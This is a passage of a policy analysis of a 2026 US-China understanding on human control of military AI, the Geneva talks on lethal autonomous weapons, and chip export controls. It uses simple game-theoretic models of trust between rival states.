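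| Bessent: AI not autonomous for major military actions | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Depends on whether a break-in is "major" |
| Bessent: no major operation begins without a person | Allowed, because the general gave the order | Probably allowed | Allowed if a person started the operation |
| Xinhua: AI always under human control | Depends on what "control" means | Depends on what "control" means | Depends on what "control" means |

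The broadest wording would ban missile defences that the US Navy has used for decades, so the presidents can hardly have meant it literally. The narrowest would let one order cover thousands of attacks, so a government could comply with it and still build the fast, barely supervised fleets that the two imaginary governments feared. All of the wordings leave unclear whether a person must approve an attack or only be able to stop it. Either side could also claim that a promise about military decisions doesn't cover an intrusion by a civilian intelligence agency.

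Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Neither government has published a means of checking it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. He added that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or widen a war. Such scenarios would help the two governments decide what counts as "major".

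According to VOA, the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xi may have accepted a military limit in private that Chinese officials chose not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a promise about weapons. American diplomats in Geneva were more cautious than Bessent. They said the presidents had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Guardian*.

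The difference matters because a public promise constrains a government only if others can cite it when the government breaks it. China can quote Bessent if the United States gives software control of a major operation, whereas the United States could answer the same move by China only with a general sentence about AI. Bessent therefore left the United States slightly more constrained than China, but he spoke on television, and there is no text that a later administration would have to repudiate.

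Each side may also doubt that the understanding will outlast the leaders who reached it. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that Trump told Xi there would be no trouble between them while both stayed in power. Trump has two years left in office. A rival that fears a change of leaders, as in Patell and Guest's model, would be more reassured by a rule that binds armed forces than by a friendship between leaders.

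The understanding is weak evidence of intentions because it requires so little of the states that agree to it. If 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of expansionists would agree, a state's agreement raises the probability that it is a security seeker from 50 per cent to about 51. The understanding would be stronger evidence if it led to a written definition, because an expansionist state would have more reason to refuse a precise limit than a vague one.

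### The Geneva conference

While Trump and Xi were meeting, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They were working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

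In March 2026 the chair of an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons said that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The group had until September to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. At the September meeting, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Two months later, Bessent described human involvement as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

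The expert group's final report still contained a list of "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch called a clear pathway to a treaty. In October, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A News reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross cited the vote when it urged governments to act. But the General Assembly decides by majority and its disarmament resolutions are not binding, so a government risks little by voting in favour.

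The Geneva conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed treaty negotiations (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports.

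Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the talks. A clear majority of states supported negotiating a binding protocol, or additional treaty, by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, all the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Friday afternoon's draft used the term "framework protocol", which hardly anyone present seemed to understand. This was later changed to an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates considered a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

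The final mandate gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the work would clarify which weapons international law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

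Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that the Russian delegation had deliberately obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording that everybody could accept. The United States still would not commit to a treaty, and proposed spending five years on agreeing a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that proposal, pointing out that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

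China, Iran, Ukraine and many European states said they were open to a new protocol. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, so neither Europe nor NATO had a single position.

The consensus rule makes China's position hard to interpret. A state that wants a treaty will support one, but a state that doesn't may also support it for the credit if it expects Russia to block it. Suppose all security seekers and half of expansionists would support a treaty that had a real chance of passing. Support would then raise trust that a state is a security seeker from 50 to 67 per cent. If 90 per cent of expansionists would support the treaty when sure of a Russian veto, trust would rise only to 53 per cent. Russia's obstruction therefore made other states' support a weaker signal, as well as preventing a treaty.

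A state that only wants security might reject a ban because it doubts that anyone could detect a rival's hidden autonomous mode, so a refusal does not prove hostility. Such a state should still be willing to discuss parts of a treaty that others can check, such as zones free of armed drones or sealed records of attacks. Russia reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, which is harder to explain by doubts about verification.

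Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty should negotiate outside the convention, which has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, agreed on a treaty this way in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could strengthen the norm against them and restrain its members, but it would not directly limit the states whose rivalry is the main concern here.

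### Chips and weapons

On 16 November, the day the Geneva conference opened and three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Bessent said that agreeing to keep people involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A government can consistently want both an advantage in chips and human control of weapons. But the restrictions are a better guide to American priorities than the understanding, because they cost American companies sales and risked Chinese retaliation.

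The restrictions may also make the United States more willing to hold back and China less willing. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each side's trust threshold is two thirds. If slower Chinese progress means that the United States loses less when it holds back and China races, the American payoff in that case (S) might rise from 0 to 1, which lowers the American threshold to one half. But China would find it harder to catch up if the United States raced, so its own S might fall to −1, which raises its threshold to three quarters. Mutual restraint needs both governments to be above their thresholds, so the restrictions could make it less likely even if Washington feels safer about cooperating.

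China can respond by relying less on American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they succeed, the United States will lose its advantage and a source of information about how much computing power China has.

Each government's weapons programme gives the other further reason to doubt its words. Trump vowed in his 2025 national security strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI, and the Pentagon's plans for 2026 put speed before testing. US forces used AI targeting to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there. Liao says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries. Neither programme breaks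 the narrowest reading of the Shenzhen understanding, under which a person could start every operation and let machines do the rest.

### Whether conduct has changed

Supporters would judge the talks by a different standard from arms control. A War on the Rocks article treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which can prevent an unwanted war without changing the balance of power. As a precedent, it cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The United States used the hotline to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and in 1987 the two governments added centres for reducing nuclear risks. The article also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

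Analysts quoted by DNA India in September expected competition over AI, chips and rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) to rule out anything more than symbolism. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

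The two views are compatible if they concern different uses of the talks. An incident channel, like the naval rules of 1972, can help two hostile governments avoid a war that neither wants. It can do this without either becoming less hostile, and the sceptics are right that the September and November statements provide very little evidence that either has.

There are few signs of changed conduct so far. The United States weakened the expert group's text in September, then sought a compromise in Geneva in November. But diplomats did not say that the Shenzhen meeting caused this shift, and Washington still opposed a binding treaty. The reports on Shenzhen mention no new orders to either country's forces. At the summit, Trump said of the technology that "we have to be careful", but he promised not to let anybody "stifle" it.

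Only days or weeks had passed, and much of the relevant conduct would be invisible anyway. The first visible evidence is likely to be administrative, such as the two governments signing the memorandum on military crisis communications, naming the offices that will run the incident channel and requiring their companies to report serious incidents. The strongest early evidence would be one government notifying the other of an intrusion that the other had not yet found.

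Seeing the channel survive a quarrel would also be informative. In August 2022 China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. In September 2026 Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". If he releases it, China will have an obvious reason to stop answering the new channel, and would have to give something up to keep it open.
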